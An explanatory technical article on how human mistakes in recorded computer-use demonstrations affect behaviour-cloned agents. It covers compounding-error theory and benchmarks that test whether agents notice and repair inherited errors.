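# Mistakes and error recovery in human demonstrations of computer use

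## What a recording of computer use contains when the person goes wrong

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates ordinary software through the same interface a person uses. It receives a picture of the screen, responds with a click, keystroke or scroll, and repeats this with each new picture until it declares the task finished. Some agents also type commands into a terminal. One common way to train such a model is to record people doing tasks on a computer. Software turns each recording into a sequence of screens and actions, and the model learns to produce the same actions.

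While recording, people open the wrong menu, mistype a name, or follow a route that leads nowhere and have to come back. Anyone building a training set from these recordings has to decide what to do with those moments, and the decision matters because agents still fail partway through long tasks. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the September 2026 standings on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark whose typical task takes more than 300 actions. The best agents earned 77.7% of the partial credit but fully completed only 44.3% of the tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to early mistakes that end up in a file or a database, where later steps build on them.

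### From a video to a list of actions

In this field, a demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task on a computer, converted into screenshots paired with actions. The recorder captures video along with every mouse movement, click, scroll and key press, and a single task can produce thousands of these events. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how these events were reduced for AgentNet, a dataset of 22,625 recorded desktop tasks. The process keeps mouse movements only as the lead-in to a click or a drag, combines scrolls in one direction into one scroll, joins consecutive key presses into a single string of text, and turns a combination such as Ctrl+C into one "hotkey" action. The result is a short list of actions from a fixed vocabulary (click here, write this, press that key, wait), the last of which ends the task as a success or a failure. AgentNet tasks average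 18.6 steps.

Each action then needs a screen image to go with it. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports using the video frame just before each action, for more than 10,000 expert recordings across 87 applications. Just before a click, however, the pointer is already on the button, so a model could learn to click wherever the pointer happens to be. Wang and colleagues therefore go back to the point where the mouse began to move, and search backward from there for the last frame that looks different.

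A trajectory is the finished recording, an ordered list of the screens and actions from the start of a task to its end. The word also covers an agent's own attempt at a task, which has the same form.

### One task in eleven steps

Suppose the instruction is to export a sheet as "March.pdf". The spreadsheet is open, the program adds the ".pdf" ending by itself, and the person does this:

| Step | Screen before the action | Recorded action | Role |
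|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spreadsheet | Open the Edit menu | Wrong |
| 2 | Edit menu open | Press Escape | Correction |
| 3 | Spreadsheet | Open the File menu | Right |
| 4 | File menu open | Choose Save As | Wrong |
| 5 | Save As window | Click Cancel | Correction |
| 6 | Spreadsheet | Open the File menu | Right |
| 7 | File menu open | Choose Export as PDF | Right |
| 8 | Export window, name box empty | Type "Mrach" | Wrong |
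| 9 | Export window, name "Mrach" | Select all and retype "March" | Correction |
| 10 | Export window, name "March" | Click Save | Right |
| 11 | Spreadsheet, file exported | End the task | Right |

Three of the eleven steps are wrong, three correct an error, and five are right. Someone who made no mistakes would need five steps: open the File menu, choose Export as PDF, type "March", click Save, and end the task.

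Those five steps differ from the five that the table marks as right. Removing the wrong steps and the corrections leaves two visits to the File menu and no typed name. To get the clean version from this recording, an editor has to drop one of the visits to the File menu and change "Mrach" to "March" at step 8. The alternative is to ask the person to do the task again.

### What behaviour cloning does with the steps

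Behaviour cloning means training a model to predict the demonstrator's next action from the task, the history and the current screen. Wang and colleagues write the quantity that the model estimates as

P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ)

where I is the instruction, each s is a screen, each a is an action, and i is the number of the step. Training raises the probability of the actions in the recording. In the usual form, it adjusts the model so as to make the sum of −log P over all the steps as small as possible. Nothing in that sum marks an action as good or bad. "Choose Save As" is one term, "choose Export as PDF" is another, and both pull on the model with the same weight.

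Steps 4 and 7 have the same screen, the spreadsheet with its File menu open, but the recorded action is Save As in step 4 and Export as PDF in step 7. A model given only the current screen would be trained on two contradictory targets and could do no better than assign each a probability of one half. A model that is also given the history can distinguish the two steps and learn to export after a cancelled Save As. However, it also learns from the same recording to choose Save As on a first visit to the File menu.

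Developers choose how much history the model receives. Wang and colleagues give theirs three screenshots by default, plus a short text account of the earlier actions. At step 7, the oldest of the three screenshots would be the one from step 5, which shows the Save As window. The Edit menu from step 2 would appear only in the text account.

A real dataset holds many people's recordings, which reduces the problem. If ninety people in a hundred choose Export at this point and ten choose Save As, a well-trained model will assign them probabilities near 90% and 10%. An agent that always takes the most likely action, as the OpenCUA agents did in their main evaluation, will then choose Export. This removes scattered mistakes but not those that most people make. An agent that instead picks actions at random in proportion to their probabilities will still choose Save As about one time in ten.

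### Kinds of wrong step, and things that only look wrong

A wrong step is an action that does not serve the task. Some wrong steps are slips, such as typing "Mrach" for "March" or clicking in the wrong place. Others are wrong choices, where the person carried out the action they intended but it was the wrong action. The person who picked Save As, for example, presumably expected to find PDF among the formats. Slips are the more common kind in AgentNet, where Hu and colleagues classed 84.3% of the original mistakes as execution errors, the class that includes invalid clicks.

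Step 1 could be either kind. The person may have aimed at File and hit its neighbour, or may have thought that exporting counts as editing. The recording looks the same either way, and video in general has this limit. Akers, Jeffries and colleagues (2012) encountered it in *Backtracking Events as Indicators of Usability Problems in Creation-Oriented Applications*, for which they recorded 54 people using SketchUp, a 3D modelling program. They showed two of the program's interface designers the clips around each backtracking command, such as undo or erase. The designers knew what the users were trying to build, but in nearly half the clips something had probably gone wrong and it was unclear what.

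A dead end is a run of steps along a route that cannot complete the task. In the example, the person opens the File menu, chooses Save As and finds no PDF option. Opening the File menu at step 3 was right in itself, but it was still part of the dead end. In a longer task, a dead end might be twenty steps through a settings panel, each sensible given the one before.

Corrections also take more than one form. Using Escape, Cancel, Undo or a browser's Back button is backtracking, which means returning to an earlier state to try another route. Retyping "March" repairs the error in place. Recovery is broader than correction, because it means noticing an error, repairing its effects and completing the task. A recording can contain a wrong step without any recovery. If the person had clicked Save with "Mrach" in the box and ended the task, the trajectory would show ten tidy-looking steps and a file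 with the wrong name. If they had noticed the error just after saving, they would have had to find the file and rename it, because the error would already have been saved to disk.

Redundant steps, such as scrolling down and up again or clicking a cell that is already selected, make no progress but do no damage. They lengthen the trajectory, and a model trained by behaviour cloning learns to copy them along with the rest of the demonstration.

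Deliberate exploration is the hardest to classify. A person who opens the Edit menu to see what is in it and then presses Escape produces the same two steps as someone who opened it while aiming for the File menu. Undo can be ambiguous in the same way. Akers and colleagues asked people to retouch images in Photoshop for 15 minutes and then had them explain each use of undo. Of the 102 undo episodes clear enough to judge, five involved no problem with the software. In two of those five, people were trying things out to learn what the program could do. In a third, someone had cleared a selection to see the picture better and then wanted the selection back.

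In SketchUp, none of the 129 clear undo episodes was a false alarm, but 63 of the 103 erase episodes were. In those, people were erasing temporary lines they had drawn for alignment, or stray edges that the program leaves behind in normal use. So undo is a good sign of trouble, unlike erasing, at least when people have a definite goal. Akers and colleagues warn that with vaguer goals, backtracking may only mean that someone is comparing designs. A task like "Export this sheet as March.pdf" has a very definite goal, but undo counts miss the kind of exploration most likely to occur in it, because opening and closing a menu leaves nothing to undo.

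### How often people go wrong

Mistakes are much more frequent in the example than in ordinary work. In the most direct measurement, *Error handling in office work with computers*, Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues (1993) observed 198 clerical employees in German firms and logged 1,155 errors. The employees spent about 10% of their computer time dealing with errors, although their work was largely routine. In more than 11% of cases they needed help, for instance from a colleague, an advisory service or a manual. The 10% figure gives little more than an order of magnitude, because office software has changed greatly since then and the figure measures a share of time rather than of steps.

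A newer estimate of lost time mostly covers problems other than the user's own mistakes. In *Frustration* (Hertzum and Hornbæk, 2023), 234 people logged every frustrating episode during an hour of normal computer use, and the average participant lost between 11% and 20% of the hour. About half of the 185 episodes were performance problems, such as slow, frozen or crashed systems, and only six came from accidentally selecting the wrong thing. People may also leave their own slips out of such a log. When Akers and colleagues asked SketchUp users why they had not reported problems that appeared in the undo and erase records, 30 of the 52 explanations were that they blamed themselves rather than the program.

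Counts of backtracking avoid that bias. The 24 people in the Photoshop test each worked for 15 minutes and produced 130 undo episodes in total, or about one per person every three minutes. Many were novices on an unfamiliar task, so this rate is probably near the high end. The researchers counted undo presses that fell close together as one episode.

On the web, the Back button has the longest record. Weinreich, Obendorf and colleagues (2008), in *Not Quite the Average*, logged 25 people's browsing over the winter of 2004–05 and set the results beside two earlier studies:

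| Period of logging | Users | Back button, share of navigation actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 107 | 35.7% |
| 1995–96 | 23 | 31.7% |
| 2004–05 | 25 | 14.3% |

Weinreich and colleagues attribute the fall in Back button use largely to changes in the web itself, where filling in forms had taken over from wandering between linked pages, and to people opening links in new windows and tabs. The fall therefore shouldn't be taken as a sign that people got better at finding their way. Firefox users who relied on tabs pressed Back for 9.9% of their navigation actions, compared with 18.3% for those who hardly used them. A project summary on CPS-VO, a research-community website, describes a substantial increase in switching between tabs in later logs from home computers.

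Pressing Back does not always mean the person made a mistake. Someone reading through search results routinely presses it after each one. In a web form, when the person presses Back to fix an entry, it is much more like Undo. A builder who counted every Back press in a set of browser recordings as a mistake would discard a lot of competent browsing.

### Eleven steps or five

Should the dataset hold the eleven steps or the five?

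A five-action trajectory contains only actions that the model's builder would want it to copy. It is shorter, takes less compute to train on, and does not teach the agent to open the Edit menu.

But the five-step version contains no screen on which anything has gone wrong. Sooner or later the trained agent will open the Save As window by mistake, and nothing in that version shows how to leave it, so one small error can grow into several. The eleven-step recording includes the Save As window, with Cancel as the next action, and the misspelt name with its correction. However, three of its eleven actions are wrong, and the model learns to imitate those too.

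As a compromise, the builder can leave a step such as "choose Save As" in the history that the model reads but not train the model to produce it.

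## Why small errors compound in agents trained on clean recordings

An agent trained on the five-step version of the export task has no Save As window in its training data. Imitation learning is the study of how machines learn by copying a demonstrator, and by 2010 its researchers had explained precisely why such a gap matters.

The argument assumes an agent that rarely picks the wrong action on the screens in the recordings, with probability ε (epsilon), say one time in fifty. If the agent is supposed to export a spreadsheet as a PDF but chooses Save As instead of Export, it reaches a screen that isn't in the recordings, and the one-in-fifty rate no longer applies. It might type "March" and click Save, creating a second spreadsheet instead of the PDF. The screen after that is also missing from the data, and the agent's next guess may be no better. This mismatch between the inputs a model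 receives in use and those in its training data is called covariate shift.

A language model may well press Cancel in a Save As window without any demonstration, since its general training included such windows. But the recordings don't guarantee that it will.

### A bound that grows with the square of the task's length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

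J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing an action in each state), π* is the demonstrator's policy, T is the number of steps, and J is the expected total cost of a run. The cost can be anything that lies between 0 and 1 at each step, for instance 1 for every step that does not serve the task.

One factor of T comes from the chance of a slip and the other from the extra cost after it. The chance of at least one slip in T steps is at most Tε, because the chance that any of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. A run with a slip adds at most T to the demonstrator's cost, since the cost of each step is at most 1, and a run without one adds nothing. Multiplying the two bounds gives an expected extra cost of at most T²ε.

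The bound needs few assumptions. The rate ε must be the agent's average rate of disagreement with the demonstrator in states the demonstrator visits, both in the training recordings and in new runs. The penalty per step must be between 0 and 1. The bound is so pessimistic because it requires no assumption about what the agent does after a mistake. It is also tight, since Ross and colleagues point to problems where the extra penalty grows with the square of T. But it is only an upper limit and is sometimes useless. For example, with ε = 0.02 and T = 50, it allows all 50 steps to be wasted.

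Ross and colleagues also prove a gentler bound, J(π*) + uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. For the Save As window, u is a step or two, because a person can click Cancel. For a file overwritten without a backup, u could be the rest of the task. However, ε here is the agent's error rate on the states it reaches itself, such as the mistakenly opened Save As window, where the agent has to click Cancel. Clean recordings do nothing directly to keep that rate low. DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues propose, has an expert label those states.

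### Fifty steps at two per cent

A toy model illustrates roughly how much errors compound. While the agent is on course, it slips with probability 0.02 at each step. Once off course, it returns with a fixed probability at each step, which represents its overall ability to recover.

The chance of completing fifty steps without a slip is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two runs in three contain at least one. If the agent never gets back on course, the probability that it is off course after step t is 1 − 0.98ᵗ. The sum of these probabilities over fifty steps is the average number of steps off course, about 19, counting the step where the slip happens. The table shows the same calculation for other chances of recovery and for a task of 300 steps, roughly the length of an OSWorld 2.0 task.

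| Chance of getting back at each step | Expected steps off course, out of 50 | Out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8 | 251 |
| 2% | 14.6 | 138 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 49 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 11.5 |

In the top row, the total at first grows roughly as εT²/2, half the Ross and Bagnell ceiling, then levels out when it includes almost every step of the task. In the other rows, the agent eventually spends a fixed share of its time off course, ε divided by the sum of ε and the chance of getting back, so the waste grows in proportion to T. The 14.6 mistakes in the 2% row match the result, at these settings, of a formula from Kääriäinen (2006) that Ross and colleagues quote. The formula is for a program that learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item but in use has to work from its own previous guess.

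Someone deciding how to spend money on data can compare the effects of reducing errors and improving recovery. Halving the error rate to 1%, with no chance of recovery, reduces the 18.8 steps to 10.9. Keeping the error rate at 2% but giving the agent a 10% chance of recovering reduces them to 7.1.

The model is crude. Real errors cluster on hard screens, some can't be undone, and an agent can waste twenty steps and still finish the job. The gap between the top and bottom rows remains despite these limitations, but the numbers are not a forecast for any particular agent.

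### The agent takes its past along

Ross and Bagnell tested their ideas on a racing game and on Mario. In a racing game, a learner that drifts towards the edge of the road and steers back to the middle has more or less undone its mistake, because it sees a familiar picture again.

A language-model agent can't leave an error behind so easily, because its own history is part of its input. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on coding agents, defines the state as the task plus every earlier action and observation. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025), also on coding agents, concludes that covariate shift affects the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls as well as the files it has changed.

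Suppose the agent in the export task opens the Edit menu by mistake and presses Escape. The screen looks as it did before, but the agent's input now includes a menu opened and closed for no reason, which no clean recording contains. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the agent can never return to a state it has left. At best it can reach a state similar enough for the model to behave normally. Errors in the history can also make further errors more likely.

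Lauffer and colleagues looked for the effect by turning trajectories into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and comparing a weaker "student" model with the stronger "expert" it was learning from. The mismatch grew as trajectories went on. This only partly supports the theory, because two competent programmers would also drift apart, and Lauffer and colleagues count differences of approach among the causes. One of their trajectories is evidence against it. The student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug, then the expert took over with all 29 turns in its history, located the bug and fixed it. This suggests that a capable model can sometimes recover from a long history of mistakes.

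OpenCUA agents read a text history of earlier actions that leaves out the reasoning behind them. Wang and colleagues found that including the reasoning did not improve the agents' performance. They suspect that it introduced hallucinations that distracted the model.

An example from the same work suggests how that could happen. The agent had to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. By its fourth action it was on the right settings page, but it followed a link to the Chrome Web Store and then clicked Sign In. In its reasoning on the sign-in page, it listed the store visit as a completed stage and signing in as the current one, so the detour had become part of the plan. In the same reasoning, it began to doubt that it needed to sign in. It pressed Back and returned to the settings page six actions after leaving it. The OpenCUA recordings kept people's mistakes in, so this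 recovery doesn't show what an agent trained only on clean recordings would do.

### Clicking the same dead button

The simplest form of compounding is an agent repeating the same action. Wang and colleagues list action repetition as one of six kinds of failure in their agents, though they did not count the failures. A wrong action has no visible effect, and the agent predicts the same action again. Occasionally it recovers, but often it keeps repeating the action indefinitely.

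If an agent sees only the current screen and always takes its most likely action, any action that leaves the screen unchanged will be repeated indefinitely, because the same input gives the same output. Including earlier actions in the input should help, since after three clicks on a greyed-out button the screen is the same but the list of actions is three clicks longer. However, clean recordings contain no failed clicks, and so no examples of a person trying something else after one. They do contain people clicking Next several times in a row, from which a model may learn that a click is usually followed by another click.

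A related weakness that Wang and colleagues list is that the agents often don't notice their errors. They may insert text one character away from the right place and judge the action correct, which leaves them no reason to undo it. They also lack a dependable way to undo and retry.

The loops show up when an agent gets more steps. OpenCUA-32B, the larger of the two main models, was tested on OSWorld-Verified, an earlier and shorter relative of OSWorld 2.0. It completed 29.7% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 34.1% with 50 and 34.8% with 100. Wang and colleagues say the gains flatten because most of the tasks need fewer than 50 actions and because agents waste the extra steps on loops and hallucinations. With the 100-step limit, failed runs averaged about 31 steps and successful ones about 12, although hard tasks would take longer in any case. These agents are from 2025, and the best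 agents now attempt far longer tasks, where a loop can do more harm.

Coding agents loop as well. Lauffer and colleagues found open models reading a file in chunks for dozens of turns, sometimes until time ran out. These loops can also get into the training data, since a trajectory with a long loop may still end in a working fix. A run of almost identical actions strongly influences the model during training, and Lauffer and colleagues found that including such trajectories could severely damage the resulting model. They discard any trajectory in which the agent takes the same action three times in a row, or issues twenty or more file-reading commands in a row.

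### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade T²ε was the standard reason to distrust behaviour cloning. Then Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), showed that under certain conditions the dependence on T disappears. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the central result. Take a set Π of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's own, and train on n recordings by maximising the log-probability of the actions, as behaviour cloning normally does. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

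D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidates and D is the Hellinger distance between the agent's trajectories and the demonstrator's, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If success on the whole task is a score between 0 and 1, the agent's expected score falls short of the demonstrator's by at most D. There is no T in the formula. In their experiments, one of them on Atari games, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task either.

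The older bound is still correct, but it takes ε as given. The newer analysis bounds the agent's loss after n recordings, and each recording of a longer task contains more actions to learn from. Suppose a thousand recordings leave the agent with a 5% chance of departing from the demonstrator at some point in a task. If that 5% holds as tasks get longer, ε is 0.1% per step for a 50-step task and about 0.017% for a 300-step one. On a task that the agent either passes or fails, its success rate is at most five percentage points below the demonstrator's, whatever the task's length. If the loss instead accumulates step by step, the bound grows linearly with the number of steps, T.

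Computer use meets most of these conditions, since the training objective is the right one, one network handles every step, and most benchmarks score a task as a whole. But it fails the condition on Π. People remember what they did ten minutes ago and know things that are not on the screen, while an OpenCUA agent gets three screenshots and some short notes. Rohatgi and colleagues give this kind of mismatch, where the demonstrator uses the full history and the model doesn't, as an example of misspecification, which means that no setting of the model reproduces the demonstrator exactly. The formula may also guarantee little for a large neural network, because log |Π| is enormous, so n must be too.

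Under misspecification, when no available model matches the demonstrator exactly, error can again grow with the length of the task, T. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases where the best available model is within a squared distance ε² of the demonstrator, measured over whole trajectories, but ordinary training returns a model whose squared distance grows like ε²T until it reaches its ceiling. No objective that is a sum of losses over the steps can remove this problem, including the objectives used when an expert labels the agent's own states. A different kind of estimator avoids the growth in principle, but it needs an optimisation that is impractical at any useful scale. For one simple family of models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can do much better.

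*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) answers that the growth depends on the yardstick. If KL divergence, the quantity that log-probability training itself drives down, replaces the Hellinger distance, the trained model is worse than the best available one by a constant factor at most, apart from the error due to limited data. I would not take much comfort from that as a builder

The KL divergence of a whole trajectory is the sum of the divergences at its steps. If even the best available model is slightly off at every step, its total divergence grows with the length of the task, and a constant multiple of that total grows just as fast.

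Another reply is that the comparison depends on how data is measured. No method beats behaviour cloning in general when data is measured in recordings. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labelled states instead, and proves that learning from an expert who labels the states the agent reaches takes fewer labels than behaviour cloning, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from.

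### Which human mistakes are worth having

Where Foster, Block and Misra's conditions hold, clean recordings produce the better agent. The agent comes to match whatever the recordings contain, so it hardly ever leaves the route if they are clean, but slips about as often as people do if they are messy. An agent that hardly ever leaves the route has little need to learn about the screens off it. The theoretical case for messy recordings therefore depends on the agent still making errors of its own, as today's agents clearly do, whether because the model can't represent the demonstrator or because there are too few recordings.

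A recorded mistake changes the set of states where such an agent's error rate is low. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes the general point that fitting the expert's data guarantees a match only near the expert's trajectories, though it studies continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces rather than menu choices. A recording that shows the Save As window and a click on Cancel extends that region to include the window, but it also teaches the agent to choose Save As slightly more often. In the toy model, the benefit outweighs the harm. If recorded mistakes doubled the error rate to 4% but gave the agent a 50% chance of getting back on course at each step, it would spend 3.6 of the 50 steps off course, compared with 18.8 for an agent trained on clean recordings.

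That calculation assumes that the agent's errors lead to situations the recordings cover. If the error rate is again 2%, but only half of the errors lead to covered situations and the agent never recovers from the rest, it spends about 11.5 steps off course on average. If nine in ten errors lead to covered situations, the average is about 4 steps. In both cases, the uncovered errors account for most of the time off course.

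Recorded mistakes are more useful for training when the agent is likely to make them too. For example, OpenCUA agents repeatedly fail to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. They have to drag across a single character and often select its neighbours as well. If a person drags too far, notices, and selects the 2 again, the recording includes a state that these agents will reach and a way to recover from it. A recording of someone typing "Mrach" and correcting it also includes a mistake and its repair, but an agent that seldom misspells words will rarely need that example.

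## How to test whether an agent notices and repairs an error

In the toy model, giving the agent a 10% chance of recovering from an error helped more than halving its error rate. People include recorded mistakes in a dataset in the hope of raising that chance, but the usual ways of scoring computer-use agents don't show whether they do.

### Matching actions against a recording

The easy way to score an agent is offline, without running any software. At each step of a human recording, the evaluator gives the model the task, the screen and the history, then compares the model's action with the recorded one. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) uses typical rules for phone tasks. A click must land inside the outline of the target, typed text must match the recorded text, and a scroll must go in the recorded direction.

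Suppose the reference is the five-step version of the export task. With the File menu open, the model picks Save As. The evaluator marks one error and moves on to the next recorded screen, the Export window, as if the model had chosen correctly. The model never has to close the Save As window. If its other four actions match, it scores 80%, whether it would have pressed Cancel or saved a second spreadsheet.

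*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) explicitly states the assumption that the model stays on the reference route. Its "semi-online" variant adds the model's reasoning to the history when the action matches the recording. Otherwise, the history uses the recording, so a wrong step still has no consequences.

The eleven-step recording would at least include the Save As window, where the expected answer is Cancel. But that tests only one step of repairing a person's error, and a model that pressed Escape instead would get no credit. At step 4 the expected answer is Save As, so a model that correctly went straight to Export would lose a point.

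*GUI-Libra* (2026) formally analyzes two problems with testing agents against recordings. A recording confirms only one action for each screen, although several may be valid, and success in live use depends on the screens that the agent's own actions produce. *ElderBench* (2026) reduces the first problem by recording several people on each task and merging their routes into a graph. An agent passes if it reaches the end of the graph and declares the task finished. It can take a detour only if someone in the recordings took the same one.

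In a live test the agent operates real software, so its mistakes have effects and it can try to undo them. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same model consistently scored higher live than offline, and attributes this to the agent being able to explore and recover in live software. Some of the gap could also come from offline matching rules that reject valid actions.

### What a success rate leaves out

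A live success rate counts recovery, but mixes it with everything else:

P(success) = P(no error) + P(error) × P(recovery given an error)

If every error the agent doesn't recover from is fatal, an agent that errs in 40% of its runs and never recovers completes 60% of its tasks. An agent that errs in 80% of its runs and recovers in half of those also completes 60%. Training on recordings that contain mistakes and corrections could teach the first agent to make both, turning it into the second without changing its benchmark score.

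*MemGUI-Agent* (2026) also argues that end-to-end success obscures individual skills. It therefore tests each step on a correct history, which suits skills such as memory but can't test recovery because the history contains no errors to repair.

### Handing over a run that has already gone wrong

The alternative is to start the agent in the middle of a failure. The test designers collect failed runs and look in each one for the root cause, the earliest wrong action without which the agent could still have completed the task. They repair any unrelated mistakes before that point. Software then resets the computer to its starting state and replays the recorded actions, stopping a chosen number of steps (the takeover depth) after the root cause. The tested agent receives the task, the history and the live screen, and continues from there without being told about the error.

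Suppose an agent that was asked to export a spreadsheet as a PDF chose Save As, typed "March", clicked Save and declared the export finished. The root cause is choosing Save As. At depth 0, the tested agent starts with the Save As window open and only has to cancel. At depth 2, it starts with the spreadsheet back on the screen and no visible sign that the PDF is missing. To find the problem, it has to read the history or look for the file.

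The test produces two scores. For awareness, another model checks whether the agent acknowledges a problem in the first thoughts it writes after the takeover. For completion, a checker determines whether the agent finished the task.

### GUI-RobustEval

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to errors that agents make through their own decisions, rather than errors that an experimenter plants. They built a benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld. It has 1,216 cases covering 11 types of error, at depths 0, 1, 3 and 5. An agent may take up to 50 steps, including those it inherits, and its scores are averages over three runs.

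| Agent | Completed, depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

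OpenCUA-32B, which learned from recordings with the human mistakes left in, falls from 45.5% to 25.9%, a relative drop of 43%. (The paper prints 53%, which is the correct figure for the smaller OpenCUA-7B.) Every agent in the table does much worse at depth 5 than at depth 0. Bu and colleagues suggest that by depth 5 the computer is further from the goal and that the inherited history misleads the agent.

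The type of error matters at least as much as the depth. Averaged over several agents, the completion rate was 45.4% after a typing error and 43.1% after a click on the wrong control. It was 12.7% when the earlier run had worked on the wrong file, cell range or slide, and 11.1% when it had failed to stop after finishing. Some categories are small, and the last covers only 13 failures, but an agent's average score over all errors would still depend on how many typing errors the test included.

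Bu and colleagues describe depth 0 inconsistently. In defining their measure, they count steps after the root cause and replay the root-cause action before the takeover, so depth 0 includes the error. In describing the experiments, they say that depth 0 contains only the verified correct steps, which would make it an error-free baseline. Their conference slides repeat the definition and put the error before the takeover, but one example on the slides, labelled depth 5, appears to show five wrong steps including the root cause, which fits the error-free reading. The definition has more support, so the 45.5% is probably OpenCUA-32B's success rate immediately after the root cause, though the question isn't fully settled. The depth-1 figure is safer to quote because at least one wrong action comes before it on either reading. OpenCUA-32B's success rate still falls from 37.2% at depth 1 to 25.9%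 at greater depth.

### CUA-Recovery-Test

Five steps is not very deep for a long office task. Hu and colleagues found that in their agents' failures, the error became evident a median of 17 steps after the root cause. It became evident in 602 cases, and in 361 of those only at the last step of the run. One agent clicked accurately throughout but miscounted a list of ten award categories as nine, entered nine as the number of trophies and placed the order.

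Hu and colleagues' test set, CUA-Recovery-Test, therefore has depths of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps. The tasks come from MyPCBench, a benchmark set on a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications. Hu and colleagues joined them into longer workflows in which one task needs the result of another. Six agents failed 619 runs on these workflows. Replaying the failures to these depths gave 2,250 starting states, which human annotators checked. Each agent starts from states in its own failed runs, sees the last 20 screenshots, and has up to 100 more steps.

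The table gives each agent's lowest and highest scores across the six depths. "Completed" means at least one of three runs finished the whole task. The clean-start column gives results by the same standard for the original MyPCBench tasks, begun from scratch.

| Agent | Clean start, completed | Own errors noticed | Completed after takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
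| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% |

No agent noticed more than 44.0% of its errors at any depth, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks. A good benchmark score doesn't show that an agent checks its own work. Kimi-K3 solves two thirds of the MyPCBench tasks from a clean start but notices at most 18.5% of the errors it inherits from its own earlier actions. OpenCUA-72B notices a larger share, though it solves only one task in twenty.

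The drop in completion between the clean-start and takeover columns is harder to interpret because the tasks differ. A MyPCBench task takes a capable agent 20 to 45 steps, while Hu and colleagues estimate 85 to 150 for a typical combined workflow. The takeover states also come only from workflows that the agent had already failed, so an agent could do badly on them without being particularly weak at recovery. GPT 5.5 still earned between 54.9% and 68.5% of the partial credit, depending on the depth.

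### Noticing an error and repairing it

Hu and colleagues also split the takeover runs by whether the agent noticed the inherited error. Averaged over the six agents, the pass rate was 15.6% when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it didn't. The difference was small but in the same direction for all six. Agents that recognised a problem often left the damaged data unchanged, or fixed part of it and missed the consequences elsewhere. At depth 5, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 44.0% of the errors but completed none of the tasks.

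Even the 3.4-point gap may overstate how much noticing an error helps, since errors that are easy to notice may also be easy to fix. The pass rates also don't match the completion rates in the table. One agent passed 34.7% of its single runs when it noticed the error and 31.1% when it didn't, yet no agent in the table completed more than 25.5% with three attempts. The two analyses evidently scored success differently, so the pass rates are useful only for comparing runs where the agent noticed the error with runs where it didn't.

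An agent judged unaware of an error can still pass. In some cases there may be little to notice. Running out of steps accounts for 12.7% of the labelled root causes, and an agent that inherits such a run with 100 fresh steps may only need to finish the job. Other agents may repair the error without mentioning it, or discover it later. Hu and colleagues judge awareness from the first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover, and Bu and colleagues from the first thought alone, so an agent that finds the mistake at its tenth step counts as unaware.

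On GUI-RobustEval, GPT 5.1 noticed about 34% of the errors both alone and when paired with Jedi-7B, which works out where to click while GPT 5.1 plans. At depth 0, however, the pair completed 55.8% of the tasks, while GPT 5.1 alone completed only 23.4%. Bu and colleagues conclude that the pair is better at repairing the errors it notices. A simpler possibility is that GPT 5.1 has trouble clicking accurately, which would also make it struggle on runs with no error to repair.

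### Telling the agent to go back

A different design separates whether an agent can undo an error from whether it is inclined to. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) start with successful runs and keep those that succeed again in three replays. They stop a run partway and have the same model deliberately take one wrong step, or about five in the long version. They then either let the agent continue with the ordinary task prompt or tell it to restore the earlier state and give it a picture of that screen. The agent passes if its final screen matches the picture almost exactly and replaying the rest of the original run's actions from there completes the task.

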